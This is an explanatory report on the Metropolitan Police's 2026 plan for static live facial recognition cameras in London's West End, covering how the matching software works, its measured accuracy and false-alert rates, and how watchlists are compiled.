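# Live facial recognition cameras in London's West End

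## What the police plan for the West End

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used LFR for several years, mostly from vans. On 23 June 2026 the force announced that it would fix LFR cameras to lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of the year. More areas of London would follow from 2027.

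The Metropolitan Police announced its plan for live facial recognition (LFR) in a news release, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the day before a speech by its Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley. Rowley said the cameras would be introduced in the West End and Soho in December. He based much of his case on a six-month pilot in Croydon, a town centre in south London, where the Met credited the cameras with 173 arrests. In a second release, *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*, the force presented the cameras alongside a plan to have police drones in every London borough by the middle of 2027.

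The West End is central London's main district for shops, theatres, restaurants and hotels, and most of it is in the borough of Westminster. Soho, a dense area of bars, clubs and restaurants, is in the middle. Oxford Street, the country's busiest shopping street, runs along Soho's northern edge. About 500,000 people walk along it every day, according to the British news agency PA, cited by the Russian outlet Prime in *Face-Recognition Cameras to Be Installed on Britain's Main Shopping Street* (2026).

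In an LFR operation, officers point a camera at a stretch of pavement. Software finds each face in the video, turns it into a list of numbers called a face template, and compares that template with those of the people on the watchlist, the set of face images the police have chosen for that operation. If two templates are similar enough, officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. The software checks everyone who crosses the camera's view, most of whom are of no interest to the police.

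### Other ways the police use cameras and faces

An ordinary CCTV camera records pictures, and somebody has to watch the screen or go back through the recording to identify the people in them. LFR automatically checks faces against a list while the people are still near enough for an officer to stop them.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, distinguishes LFR from two other techniques in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). One of these, retrospective facial recognition, starts from a picture of an unknown person, usually after a crime. The picture may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media, and software compares it with photographs police took of people they arrested. A trained operator looks at the results, and an investigator then checks any match. Police forces run more than 25,000 of these searches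 a month on the Police National Database, a shared store of police records. The Met also has its own system, which can for now search only part of the force's custody photographs, according to its facial recognition page.

Police can therefore already use footage from an ordinary camera in Soho for a face search the next morning. Figures for "facial recognition" that appear without further explanation may include such retrospective searches. For example, the Home Office reports that police used the technology to identify 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024. Those were all retrospective searches, so the number does not show what LFR cameras can do.

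The remaining technique is operator-initiated facial recognition. An officer uses a phone app to photograph someone they are already dealing with and search for a match on the spot, which can identify the person without arresting them and taking them to a police station. South Wales Police and Gwent Police were using it when the Home Office published its factsheet in December 2025. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, told members of the London Assembly that the Met would try it too, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to 'trial' handheld facial recognition tech*. The Met has since described a six-month trial, open to a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles. LFR, by contrast, checks each passer-by, and an officer gets involved only if there is an alert.

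### From van to lamppost

Police call a single LFR operation a deployment. It has a set place, a start and end time, a watchlist and officers on the ground. Until Croydon, the Met ran its deployments from vans that carried both the cameras and the computers. Wilding and Boffey counted four of these vans in their spring 2025 investigation, *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*.

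The Met calls an LFR camera static when it is mounted on a lamppost or other existing street furniture. The force first used static cameras in Croydon, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. It placed them at two spots, at the north and south ends of the high street, and ran 24 deployments there between October 2025 and March 2026.

The Met says the matching in Croydon worked as it does in a van. Staff monitored the camera feeds remotely, so the force needed no van at the kerb and could send its vans elsewhere. Specialist LFR officers and the local neighbourhood team still went out for every deployment to answer alerts and talk to the public. Officers drew up a separate watchlist for each deployment no more than 24 hours beforehand and deleted it afterwards.

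A camera can stay on a lamppost all year, but if the Met keeps to the Croydon method, it will be useful only when a team of officers is standing nearby. Installing more cameras would give the force more locations to choose from, but would not by itself increase the number of hours it can use them.

A van also leaves at the end of the shift, while a static camera stays up between deployments. This may be the bigger difference for passers-by. A police van surrounded by signs is conspicuous, but a camera on a lamppost probably looks much the same on or off, so people have to rely on signs and social media posts to know that a deployment is under way. The Home Office says police will put up such signs wherever they use LFR. When the Met tried LFR in the West End in December 2018, it promised an "overt" operation with posters and leaflets, but people told Dearden (2018), in *Facial recognition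 cameras scanning unwitting tourists and Christmas shoppers*, that they had not realised the police were scanning them.

The Met said it would move the cameras when officers saw crime shift to other places or criminals change their tactics. It gave no minimum or maximum time for a camera to stay in one place, and did not explain who would decide to move it.

### "Blanketed", "permanent" and always on

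The Met did not announce that it would "blanket" the West End with cameras or run them continuously, although its wording does not flatly rule out either. The first claim came from headlines and the second from one widely shared report.

The West End cameras will very likely be switched on only during police deployments. In June the Met wrote, "Cameras are only activated during deployments, when officers are present on the ground," but the sentence comes in a passage about the Croydon pilot, and the force did not repeat it for the West End. Two trade publications took it to apply to both places: Computer Weekly in *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) and Local Government Lawyer in *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026). The Home Office also describes all LFR deployments as time-bound and geographically limited. And if officers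 delete the watchlist when a deployment ends, a camera left running overnight has nothing to compare faces with. To run LFR around the clock, the Met would have to change how it handles watchlists or run deployments back to back, and it has announced no plan to do either.

In its June announcement, the Met set no limit on the hours or number of deployments in the West End. A camera could be live there one afternoon a week or every day of the Christmas season and still fit what the Met has said. The 24 Croydon deployments averaged slightly less than one a week, but in the summer of 2025 the Met was preparing for up to ten a week across London, according to Biometric Update's *London police can use live facial recognition 10 times a week*.

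Whether the cameras will be permanent is harder to judge. The Met said they would "not be permanent in any one location". Local Government Lawyer used "permanent" in its headline and "semi-permanent" in the article, which quoted the Met's phrase and then argued that the force wanted a lasting, widespread network whose parts could move. Both descriptions can be true, because the police may take down any one camera and still keep others in the West End for as long as they want. The Met gave no end date. In its release, only Dee Corsi, chief executive of New West End Company, which represents businesses in the district, called the West End scheme a pilot. The Met used that word only for Croydon.

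In Croydon, the label "permanent" did not match how police used the cameras. Biometric Update, citing the newspaper Metro, reported in July 2025 that the town was about to get the country's first permanent LFR deployment. Police then used cameras at two sites on 24 occasions over six months.

The Met spoke of cameras "across the West End and Soho", which sounds broad, but also of crime hotspots, which sounds much narrower. The word "blanketed" fits an earlier scheme better. Wilding and Boffey found that the Met and South Wales Police had asked the Home Office for £1.6 million to build permanent networks of LFR cameras covering the West End and Cardiff's railway station, which would create what the bid called a "zone of safety". The Met then scaled back the West End part and went to Croydon instead, but told reporters that it might return to the idea. The June 2026 plan is plainly a return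 to it in some form, but the Met has not disclosed whether the cameras will be as dense as in the original bid.

### Dozens, hundreds, or no number at all

The Met's release contains no figure for the number of cameras. Published estimates differ by something like a factor of ten.

The lower number comes from Foot's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, a report in the local newspaper Westminster Extra three days after the announcement. Foot wrote that the police had announced "dozens" of static cameras for central London. He does not name a source for the number, which may have come from a police briefing.

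The higher figure appeared in October. Emarat Al Youm's *London Watches Shoppers' Faces on Oxford Street* (2026), an article in an Arabic-language newspaper from the United Arab Emirates, says the police are preparing to switch on hundreds of static cameras on Oxford Street alone. The article draws on the Daily Mail and is far removed from anyone with direct knowledge of the plans. The number is also hard to believe. Oxford Street is a little under two kilometres long, so even 200 cameras would mean roughly one every ten metres. The Met covered a high street in Croydon from two positions.

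"Dozens" of cameras across the whole West End is plausible, but the figure comes from a single newspaper report. The number is currently unknown outside the police and their partners, and they may still have been deciding it in June. Corsi said that her company was still working with the Met to "explore funding opportunities". Westminster City Council's cabinet member for enforcement, Caroline Sargent, called LFR a police project and told Local Government Lawyer that the council might help with "shared assets, permissions or talking to other organisations". Static cameras need both funding and posts to mount them on, so both negotiations could affect how many are installed.

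The figures for the rest of London are also uncertain. Big Brother Watch's *Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed in West End* (2026), the privacy campaign group's short summary of the Guardian's coverage, gives a figure of six more areas in the coming year. The Met's release mentions only "additional high crime areas", to be identified with the help of local councils, and Local Government Lawyer noted that the force had set no upper limit on the number of locations.

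Oxford Street is the only site in the West End that the reports name. It is much more crowded than Croydon. Over the entire pilot, the Met counted just over 470,000 people walking past its cameras, or nearly 20,000 per deployment. Oxford Street gets more people than the pilot's total in a single day. Foot wrote that the new cameras would scan hundreds of thousands of faces daily. That is possible with crowds this large, but only on days when the Met ran the cameras for many hours and pointed them where most people would pass.

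### From the first trials to December 2026

The Met began testing LFR in London in 2016. The West End trial that Dearden reported on took place in the week before Christmas 2018, so the cameras due this December would arrive almost exactly eight years after the force first scanned Christmas shoppers there.

By 2020 the Met had moved live facial recognition (LFR) from trials to operational use. It used large signs, leaflets and social media posts for an early deployment in Westminster, which The Independent covered. The mayor's office said it had asked the police for reassurance that they were meeting an ethics panel's conditions. On 7 July 2022 officers took LFR to Oxford Circus, the junction halfway along Oxford Street. They scanned about 15,600 people and made three arrests, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*.

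In 2025 the Met postponed its West End network, prepared to deploy LFR more often across London and, in October, began the Croydon pilot, which ended in March 2026. In April the High Court upheld the Met's LFR policy, and the announcement about the West End came two months later.

The mayor was remaking Oxford Street at the same time. In the Mayor of London's *Mayor confirms next steps*, Khan instructed the city's transport authority to clear traffic from the stretch between Orchard Street and Great Portland Street by the end of the summer. On 4 March 2026, Big Brother Watch's *Live Facial Recognition use not ruled out in Oxford Street's pedestrianisation plans* (2026) relayed a Metro report that the use of live facial recognition there was unconfirmed but still possible.

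On 12 August, several newspapers reported that Khan wanted LFR cameras on the new pedestrian street. The reports differed on how firm the idea was. *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) collected the headlines. The Guardian's said cameras were "to be used" there, while the Times's said only that Khan had suggested them. *Liberty responds to Oxford Street facial recognition plans* (2026), from the civil liberties group Liberty, referred more cautiously to reports that permanent cameras "could be deployed". Since Oxford Street is part of the West End, the mayor's idea did not obviously add anything to the Met's June announcement except the name of a specific street.

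On 23 October, three days before a large part of Oxford Street closed to traffic, Prime relayed a PA report that cameras would go up on Oxford Street in December and that the Met intended to bring the technology to other streets in the West End and Soho afterwards. In June the Met had promised static cameras "across the West End and Soho" by the end of the year. If the report is accurate, the plan has become slower or more gradual since then, with only Oxford Street given a date before the year's end. The Met does not appear to have announced a change, and it may always have meant to start with Oxford Street.

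The surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest summarised reports that the Met would deploy "permanent" cameras in December. Emarat Al Youm's article, published on 27 October, also described the police as still preparing. The Crow's Nest headline, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), was in the present tense, so a reader skimming the news that week could easily have thought the cameras were already running.

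As of 5 December 2026, there is no known report of a working static camera in the West End. This is weak evidence that none has been installed, since the Met could fix a camera to a lamppost some time before using it, without any publicity. The Met's facial recognition page doesn't mention Oxford Street, but probably only because nobody has updated it. On 19 November, the page still listed revised LFR policy documents as expected "by March 2026". The Met's deadline for the West End and Soho is the end of December.

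## How the software compares a face with a list

A camera on a lamppost supplies the video, and NeoFace, a program made by the Japanese company NEC, does the matching. According to Surrey Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Report*, police agreed nationally to use NeoFace in LFR vans, and the Met already had it in its own vans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* names the same software in covering the Croydon pilot, so the Met has apparently kept it for static cameras.

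The exact version is less certain. The Metropolitan Police says on its facial recognition page that it currently uses the algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested in 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) identifies that algorithm as NeoFace V4 with a component called the HD5 Face Detector. Part of the Met's page was out of date in November 2026, so the force may have installed a newer version without mentioning it there.

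Mansfield's study is also the best public evidence of how the software performs in the West End. The NPL recruited about 400 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, and had them walk past police LFR cameras in the ordinary crowd on three days on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each participant's badge after every walk, so they knew who had passed and when. Later they replayed the video through NeoFace with a list of about 178,000 police custody photographs. They added the participants to the list in one run to measure how often the software recognised them, and left them out in another so that any alert about a participant had to be false. Each result is based on about 4,000 walks.

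### From a video frame to a face template

When a woman walks along Oxford Street towards a camera, the software first has to find her face in the video. It can do this reliably only within an area the Met calls the zone of recognition. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explained in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that this zone is usually smaller than the camera's full view. Further away, a face covers too few pixels for the software to find it reliably.

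Police can adjust how good an image of a face must be before the software compares it with the list. For the London footage, the NPL initially required at least 60 pixels between the eyes and limited how far the head could turn or tilt. If the settings are too strict, the software skips some faces. Looser settings let in more faces, but some of those are blurred or half turned away and more likely to match the wrong person. The extra faces also take more computing, so the software may have to skip video frames to keep up with the crowd. When Mansfield's team loosened two of the settings for London, the share of listed participants whom NeoFace recognised rose from 85% to 89%, and the number of walks that set off a false alert rose from ten to twelve.

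After finding a face, a face recognition program normally aligns it by locating points such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotating and resizing the picture until those points are in standard positions. Without this step, tilting the head would change the result almost as much as replacing the face with another person's.

The software feeds the aligned picture into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings come from training on examples. The network outputs the face template, typically a few hundred numbers. No single number measures a recognisable feature such as the length of the nose, and a template is useful only for comparison with others from the same network. Police run every watchlist photograph through the network before a deployment, and the software then does the same with each face it finds in the street.

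### Training the network

The details of NeoFace's training are not public, but the usual methods are well known. Developers gather a very large number of photographs, with several of each person, and label each one with the person's identity. The network's settings are random at the start, and so are its templates.

In one common method, known as triplet loss, each training step uses three photographs. Two of them, A and P, show the same person, and N shows someone else. The network computes a template for each, and the training program measures the distance between the templates:

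error = max(0, distance(A, P) − distance(A, N) + m)

Here m is a safety margin. Suppose it is 0.2, the two pictures of one person are 0.9 apart, and the stranger is only 0.7 away. The error is 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.4. The program then changes the network's settings very slightly to reduce the error. If the stranger is further away than the matching picture by at least the margin, the error is zero and nothing changes. After millions of these steps, templates made from pictures of one person tend to be close together and far from those of other people.

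Developers train many newer systems differently, by having the network identify the person in each training photograph. They then remove the identification step and use the templates the network produces.

The network learns a general way of measuring faces that also works on people who were not in the training photographs, so officers can load a new watchlist for each deployment without retraining it. It tends to work less well on kinds of picture that were rare in training, such as faces filmed from above or in poor light.

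### Comparing two templates

A common way to compare templates is cosine similarity. It treats each template as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For templates a and b with three numbers each, the formula is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

The top of the fraction multiplies the two templates number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides this sum by the lengths of the two arrows, so that only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

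In this example, a wanted man's watchlist template is (2, 1, 2) and the threshold is 0.60. The first passer-by has the template (2, 2, 1). The top half is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both arrows have length 3, so the bottom half is 3 × 3 = 9 and the similarity is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. This is above the threshold, so it causes an alert. A second passer-by has the template (1, −2, 2), also of length 3. The top half is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and the similarity is 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44, which is too low to cause an alert.

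A real template works the same way but has more numbers. NEC's formula is not public, and its scores run from zero to one, according to Computer Weekly. A NeoFace score of 0.60 may therefore not be a cosine of 0.60.

The software compares a passer-by's face with every image on the watchlist, keeps only the best score, and raises an alert if that score reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, the system immediately deletes the person's facial template and blurs their face on the operator's screen. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, NeoFace ignored repeat alerts about the same person within 30 seconds, so that one walk past the camera could not produce several.

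### Where to put the threshold

Two pictures of one person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but the scores overlap, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Mansfield's team also searched the list with about 4,000 still photographs of the participants. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. Thirteen of the correct matches scored lower than that, so no threshold could have accepted all the correct matches and rejected all the wrong ones.

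The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is typical of two photographs of the same person. When both were on the list, the software always ranked the right twin first. But if the police were looking for only one of them, the other would very probably set off an alert.

The street footage shows the trade-off more directly. Mansfield ran it at five thresholds with the stricter face detection settings:

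| Threshold | Listed participants recognised | False alert rate, list of 178,000 | Estimated false alert rate, list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would catch nine more of every hundred wanted people who walk past, but false alerts would more than quadruple. Raising it to 0.64 would miss six more in every hundred. The test produced no false alerts at 0.64, but 4,000 walks are too few to rule them out. For a list of 10,000 images, Mansfield could conclude only that the false alert rate at that setting was probably below 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000.

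The Met's facial recognition page gives no threshold. NEC's default is 0.60, and Mansfield recommended that police stay at or above it where possible, partly because false alerts at lower settings fell disproportionately on Black people. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, published in July 2024, reported that South Wales Police usually used 0.62 and that no law or formal policy required a particular number. The Met most likely uses 0.60 or slightly higher.

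The threshold may not be the same every day. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition both for the Met and nationally, suggested to Biometric Update that police might lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack in progress. This makes sense if officers are hunting for one dangerous person, since stopping a few wrong people may do less harm than letting the attacker walk past, but the balance is very different when they are looking for a shoplifter.

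Police have already argued over this trade-off in retrospective searches. The NPL found possible bias in the Police National Database's software, which another company supplies, and police chiefs ordered a higher threshold. Forces then complained that they were getting too few leads, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*.

A threshold is also meaningless without the name of the software. Essex Police promised to set its LFR system at "0.6 or above" to treat different groups fairly. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test of NeoFace, while Essex used a Corsight product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. Corsight's scores are on a different scale. The NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight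 Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), for which testers replayed the 2022 footage through that software, gives its main results at a threshold of 55. The Met will also need to retest its threshold if NEC changes how NeoFace calculates its scores.

### Why a longer list means more false alerts

Each image on the watchlist is another chance for an innocent passer-by to resemble somebody. Call the chance of a false match in a single comparison p, and the number of images on the list N. The chance of avoiding a false match with one image is 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of avoiding one with all N images is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

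1 − (1 − p)^N

Mansfield's results give a rough value for p, the chance that comparing a face with one image produces a false alert. With the looser face detection settings and a threshold of 0.60, the software gave 12 false alerts in 4,000 walks, comparing the person's face with 178,000 images each time. Counting one comparison per image per walk, that is 12 false alerts in 712 million comparisons, so p is about 1 in 59 million.

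With 1,000 images on the list, the formula gives each passer-by a chance of about 0.0017%, or 1 in 59,000, of setting off a false alert. With 10,000 images, the chance is about 0.017%, or 1 in 5,900. On the busiest day in Mansfield's study of Oxford Street, an estimated 38,000 people walked towards the cameras. The shorter list would probably have produced one false alert or none that day, and the longer one about six.

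For chances this small, the formula gives almost the same result as multiplying p by N, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts. The increase slows only when false matches are common. If p were 1 in 10,000, a list of 10,000 images would give a false match for 63% of passers-by, not the 100% that multiplying would give.

A longer list has very little effect on how often the software recognises a person who is on it. The correct image gets the same score however many others there are, so adding images loses a correct match only if one of them scores higher. Police can raise the threshold to offset the extra false matches from a longer list, but then they miss more people who are on it. N is the number of images on the list, not the number of people. Officers may add several photographs of one suspect to improve the chance of recognising him, and each photograph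 slightly raises everyone else's risk of a false match.

The formula's assumption of independence is not quite right. Both false alerts at a threshold of 0.62 involved the same participant. In the searches with still photographs, another participant scored above 0.60 against five different people on the list, and Mansfield could not find out why. Most passers-by therefore have a lower risk of a false alert than the formula predicts, but a few have a much higher risk and may set off false alerts repeatedly.

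To estimate the result for a real watchlist of 10,000 images, the NPL divided its result for 178,000 images by 17.8 instead of testing the shorter list. But the software raises at most one alert when a person passes, even if that person resembles five people on the list. If such cases are common, the count for the long list misses some false matches, and dividing it gives a figure that is somewhat too low for the short list. The error is probably small at high thresholds, where false matches are rare. The NPL used the same kind of scaling for Corsight, so its finding that a list of 18,000 gives ten times as many false alerts as one of 1,800 is also a calculation.

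### What lowers the score

NEC's software does very well with good photographs. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, from about 2020, quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as calling an earlier version, NEC-3, "on many measures, the most accurate we have evaluated". In Mansfield's searches with still photographs, the right person came top of the list every time. On street video, the same algorithm recognised the same people 89% of the time at a threshold of 0.60. The threshold explains little of the gap, since so few of the still photographs gave low scores. Most of it must come from filming people as they walk through a crowd.

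Light matters most around the eyes. The low-scoring photographs typically had reflections in glasses, frames that covered part of the eyes, or shadows over the eye sockets. Five phone photographs scored between 0.55 and 0.64 when compared with the right person. Glasses were the problem in four of them and strong sun in the fifth.

The filming took place on five bright summer days, so the study does not show how rain or darkness affects recognition. The Met plans to start in the West End in December, when the sun sets at about 4 pm. The Croydon pilot ran through a winter, but its arrest figures do not count wanted people who walked past unrecognised.

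During the National Physical Laboratory's tests in Cardiff, the cameras failed on a day when the temperature reached 33 °C, and police quickly set up a single replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in its video were smaller and turned further from the camera, and the software recognised significantly fewer participants. When the testers later set the software to accept smaller and less frontal faces, accuracy returned to its earlier level. A static camera should be easier to set up properly, because installers can take their time and its position stays the same. Mounting it high on a lamppost would help it film over people's heads, but at a steeper angle to their faces.

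The software is less likely to recognise people in a crowd because some faces are hidden. Mansfield found that it recognised 91% of participants when no more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it recognised 91% of participants taller than 170 cm but 77% of those who were shorter. Oxford Street before Christmas is likely to be at least as crowded, so shorter people may be more likely than taller people to pass unrecognised there.

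Best and worst days differed between programs. NeoFace's lowest recognition rate was 83%, on Oxford Street on 16 July 2022, and its highest was 94%, in Cardiff. Corsight's highest was 93%, at Piccadilly Circus, and its lowest was 84%, on Oxford Street on 7 July. NeoFace recognised 90% that day. Police therefore cannot assume that a site where one program works well will suit another.

Face masks and scarves hide much of the face that the network uses for comparison. Mansfield did not test them, but NIST tested masks in 2020 by digitally drawing them onto photographs and comparing these with unmasked pictures of the same people. The best algorithms failed in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without masks, and many others did far worse. Developers have since improved their software for masked faces, but those improvements were also measured on clear photographs, not on people in a crowd.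 Participants in the NPL study were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Many shoppers will look down at theirs, and some wanted people will hide their faces on purpose.

Ageing has a similar effect, because as a face changes over the years, its template becomes less like the one on the watchlist. The NPL photographed its participants within a day or two of filming them, in even light and against a plain background, but a real watchlist may contain a custody photograph from years ago. Mansfield expected recent pictures to give better results but could not measure by how much.

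Poor watchlist photographs can also cause false alerts. A dark or blurred photograph shows less of what distinguishes one face from another, so its template may be similar to those of many strangers. NeoFace rejected about 2,000 of the custody photographs supplied for the study, including some taken from the side. The NPL could have loosened the settings to accept them but chose not to, because poor images had caused extra false alerts in earlier deployments.

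The NPL's test put NeoFace at a disadvantage by using saved, compressed video, which sometimes had visible defects that a live feed would not have. But the test also had recent studio-style photographs, summer light and participants who kept their heads up, so the Met would probably recognise fewer than 89% of wanted people on an ordinary day in the West End.

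## Who is on the watchlist and what happens to the data

In its factsheet, the UK government calls a watchlist "a specific list of people wanted by the police". The Met's current LFR policy, which took effect on 11 September 2024, is broader. It lets officers list several kinds of people whom nobody is trying to arrest, including registered sex offenders, missing people and some victims of crime. Holgate and Farbey quoted much of the policy in their judgment.

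The purpose of a deployment determines who qualifies for the watchlist. The policy permits three purposes: policing a hotspot, protecting an event or critical infrastructure, and finding a particular person whom intelligence places at a location. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the year's deployments up to 16 October. All were for crime hotspots except 15 at events such as football matches. A crime hotspot is roughly a small area where crime is high or rising fast by the standards of that part of London. The Met describes the West End in the same terms, so the new cameras will almost certainly operate under the hotspot rules.

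### Who can go on a hotspot list

At a crime hotspot, the list may include:

- people the local police command is looking for, if officers have reasonable grounds to suspect them of a recordable offence (broadly, one that goes on national police records) of a type linked to that hotspot
- people the Met suspects of a serious crime
- people wanted by the courts
- people under a court order who could face arrest for breaking it, if the order relates to a type of offence linked to the hotspot
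- offenders under restrictions through Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements, a scheme in which police, prisons and probation jointly supervise violent and sexual offenders

The policy lists eleven broad types of offence, including theft, violence, drugs, fraud and immigration. The officer who asks for a deployment names the main ones at that hotspot. On Oxford Street these would surely include theft, so a man whom Westminster's officers suspect of shoplifting could go on the watchlist. If officers in Croydon were looking for him instead, he would not qualify as a local suspect. But if a court issued a warrant for him after he missed a court date, he would qualify anywhere in London.

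People under court orders may be doing nothing wrong when a camera picks them out. In February 2026, live facial recognition cameras in Croydon alerted officers to a registered sex offender. The Metropolitan Police said officers checked whether he was obeying his court order and found that he was in contact with a child under 16 and had indecent images of children. He later received a two-year prison sentence. Nothing in the Met's account suggests that he was wanted at the time, or that just being in Croydon broke the order.

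The national guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, is stricter on this point. It mentions people whose presence at the location would itself break their bail conditions or a court order, while the Met requires only that breaking the order in some way could lead to arrest. The guidance also allows watchlists to include people who present a risk of harm to others, which probably covers most supervised sex offenders but less obviously covers someone under an order about shoplifting.

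The Met can add missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime to a hotspot list only if specific intelligence suggests that they will be in the area. The policy also allows deployments at missing-person hotspots, where the list would include everyone the Met is looking for as missing, but the 2026 record contains none. A missing teenager could therefore walk past a live camera on Oxford Street without triggering an alert, unless officers had a reason to expect them there.

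None of the categories has a minimum age, but the policy includes separate guidance on children. Garbett (2026) says in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that children have been on the Met's lists. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using LFR and wants any future law to keep children off watchlists.

The public cannot find out how many children are on the watchlists. The College of Policing says officers should record, for each deployment, whether the list includes anyone they believe to be under 18 or under 13. When asked how many children were on the list for a deployment in Chinatown, in the West End, on 19 January 2024, the Metropolitan Police replied in *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.24.035288* that it had deleted the list and held no figures. It added that it could have withheld them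 anyway under a law enforcement exemption. It gave the same answer about ethnicity and about how many people on the list were wanted for arrest.

The categories may become narrower. In November 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, reportedly told police to use the cameras to find wanted criminals. The source is *Facial Recognition Security* (2026), a blog post by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, based on press coverage. Taken literally, her instruction would exclude missing people and supervised offenders who are not wanted, but she may well have used "wanted criminals" in the same loose sense as in the factsheet.

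### Who approves it

Met officers both request and approve deployments. The officer who wants one applies in writing, giving the purpose, the place and the main types of offending, and attaches assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. A superintendent or more senior officer must approve the application, according to Garbett. In an urgent case an inspector can approve it but must inform a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent then decides whether the deployment continues.

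The authorising officer must be satisfied that the deployment as a whole is likely to achieve its purpose, that no less intrusive method would do, and that the expected benefit is fairly balanced against the interference with people's rights. For each person on the list, the test Holgate and Farbey described is whether he or she fits one of the categories.

Critics think this is too little. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts* sets out the argument that police should have to justify each entry by the person's circumstances, not include people wholesale by type of crime. The Met could hardly do this with its present lists. Officers draw up each list within 24 hours of the deployment, so a list of 18,000 would leave them less than five seconds per entry even if they worked the whole time. They almost certainly pull most of the names from police databases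 by category.

Somebody has already made a decision about most of these people, such as a judge who issued a warrant, and the Met could fairly cite this in its defence. But that decision was about arrest or, for people under court orders, something short of arrest. Garbett points out that many of the orders date from before LFR was widespread, so whoever imposed them may not have expected the person to end up on a face recognition list as a result.

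### Photographs of people never convicted

Most watchlist photographs probably come from police custody. The College of Policing allows custody images and other pictures that originate with the police. Officers normally take custody photographs after an arrest, before anyone knows whether the person will be charged, so the stored images include many people who were never convicted.

In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy for keeping custody photographs was unlawful. Since a Home Office review in 2017, people without a conviction have been able to ask for deletion, and police are supposed to agree unless they have an exceptional reason to refuse. Deletion therefore depends on the person asking, and many people presumably do not know that they can.

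Biometric Update's *London police tout success of FRT, flout rules* reported that the country's biometrics commissioner was among the critics of the Met's use of facial recognition. The UK government told a parliamentary committee that it was working with police chiefs to make forces consistent in how they keep and use custody images, which implies that forces' practices differed.

Police can put someone on an LFR watchlist only if the person fits one of the categories, so an old custody photograph is not enough by itself. Suppose police arrested a woman in 2019 and released her without charge. The software will not compare her face with that photograph when she walks past an LFR camera today. If she becomes a suspect in a theft next year, officers may use the 2019 picture to look for her, though perhaps they should have deleted it by then. Keeping old photographs has a larger effect on retrospective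 facial recognition, which searches the custody photographs themselves.

The Met has at least considered the issue of unlawfully retained images on the watchlist. When the person who asked about Chinatown requested any assessment of it, the force referred them to a page of its data protection impact assessment.

### Lists of 18,000

The Met's watchlists have grown much longer since 2022. Computer Weekly reports that the list for a deployment in Westminster in February of that year had 9,756 images. Biometric Update's *UK privacy concerns mount as police facial recognition scans surpass 50k*, citing the Telegraph, gives under 7,000 for 2022 and over 16,000 for 2025, so other lists in 2022 must have been shorter. The list used in Ilford, in east London, on 6 January 2026 had 16,843 entries. By 16 October the figure was 18,561, about 10% more.

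The watchlists used at Oxford Circus, in the West End, had 17,282 entries in February, 17,927 in April, 18,100 in July and 18,461 in September. The largest figure for any deployment this year is 18,800, at Piccadilly Circus on 7 April. That figure may be a typing error, since the list used in North Finchley on the same day had 17,820 entries and the record has several obvious mistakes in its dates.

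The published sizes do not show why the lists grew. London may have more people with outstanding warrants, or officers may be adding more categories of people or more photographs of each person. A longer list produces more false alerts for people who are not on it.

The Met calls each list "bespoke" and "intelligence-led". Garbett suspects that the force keeps a base list and adds to it. The 2026 record mostly supports her. Lists for deployments on the same day at opposite ends of London usually differ by no more than a few dozen entries. On 6 January the list in Harrow, in the north-west, was nine entries shorter than the one in Ilford. If local suspects made up much of the total, the sizes would vary far more. Even the event deployments, which have their own categories under the policy, had lists of about the usual length.

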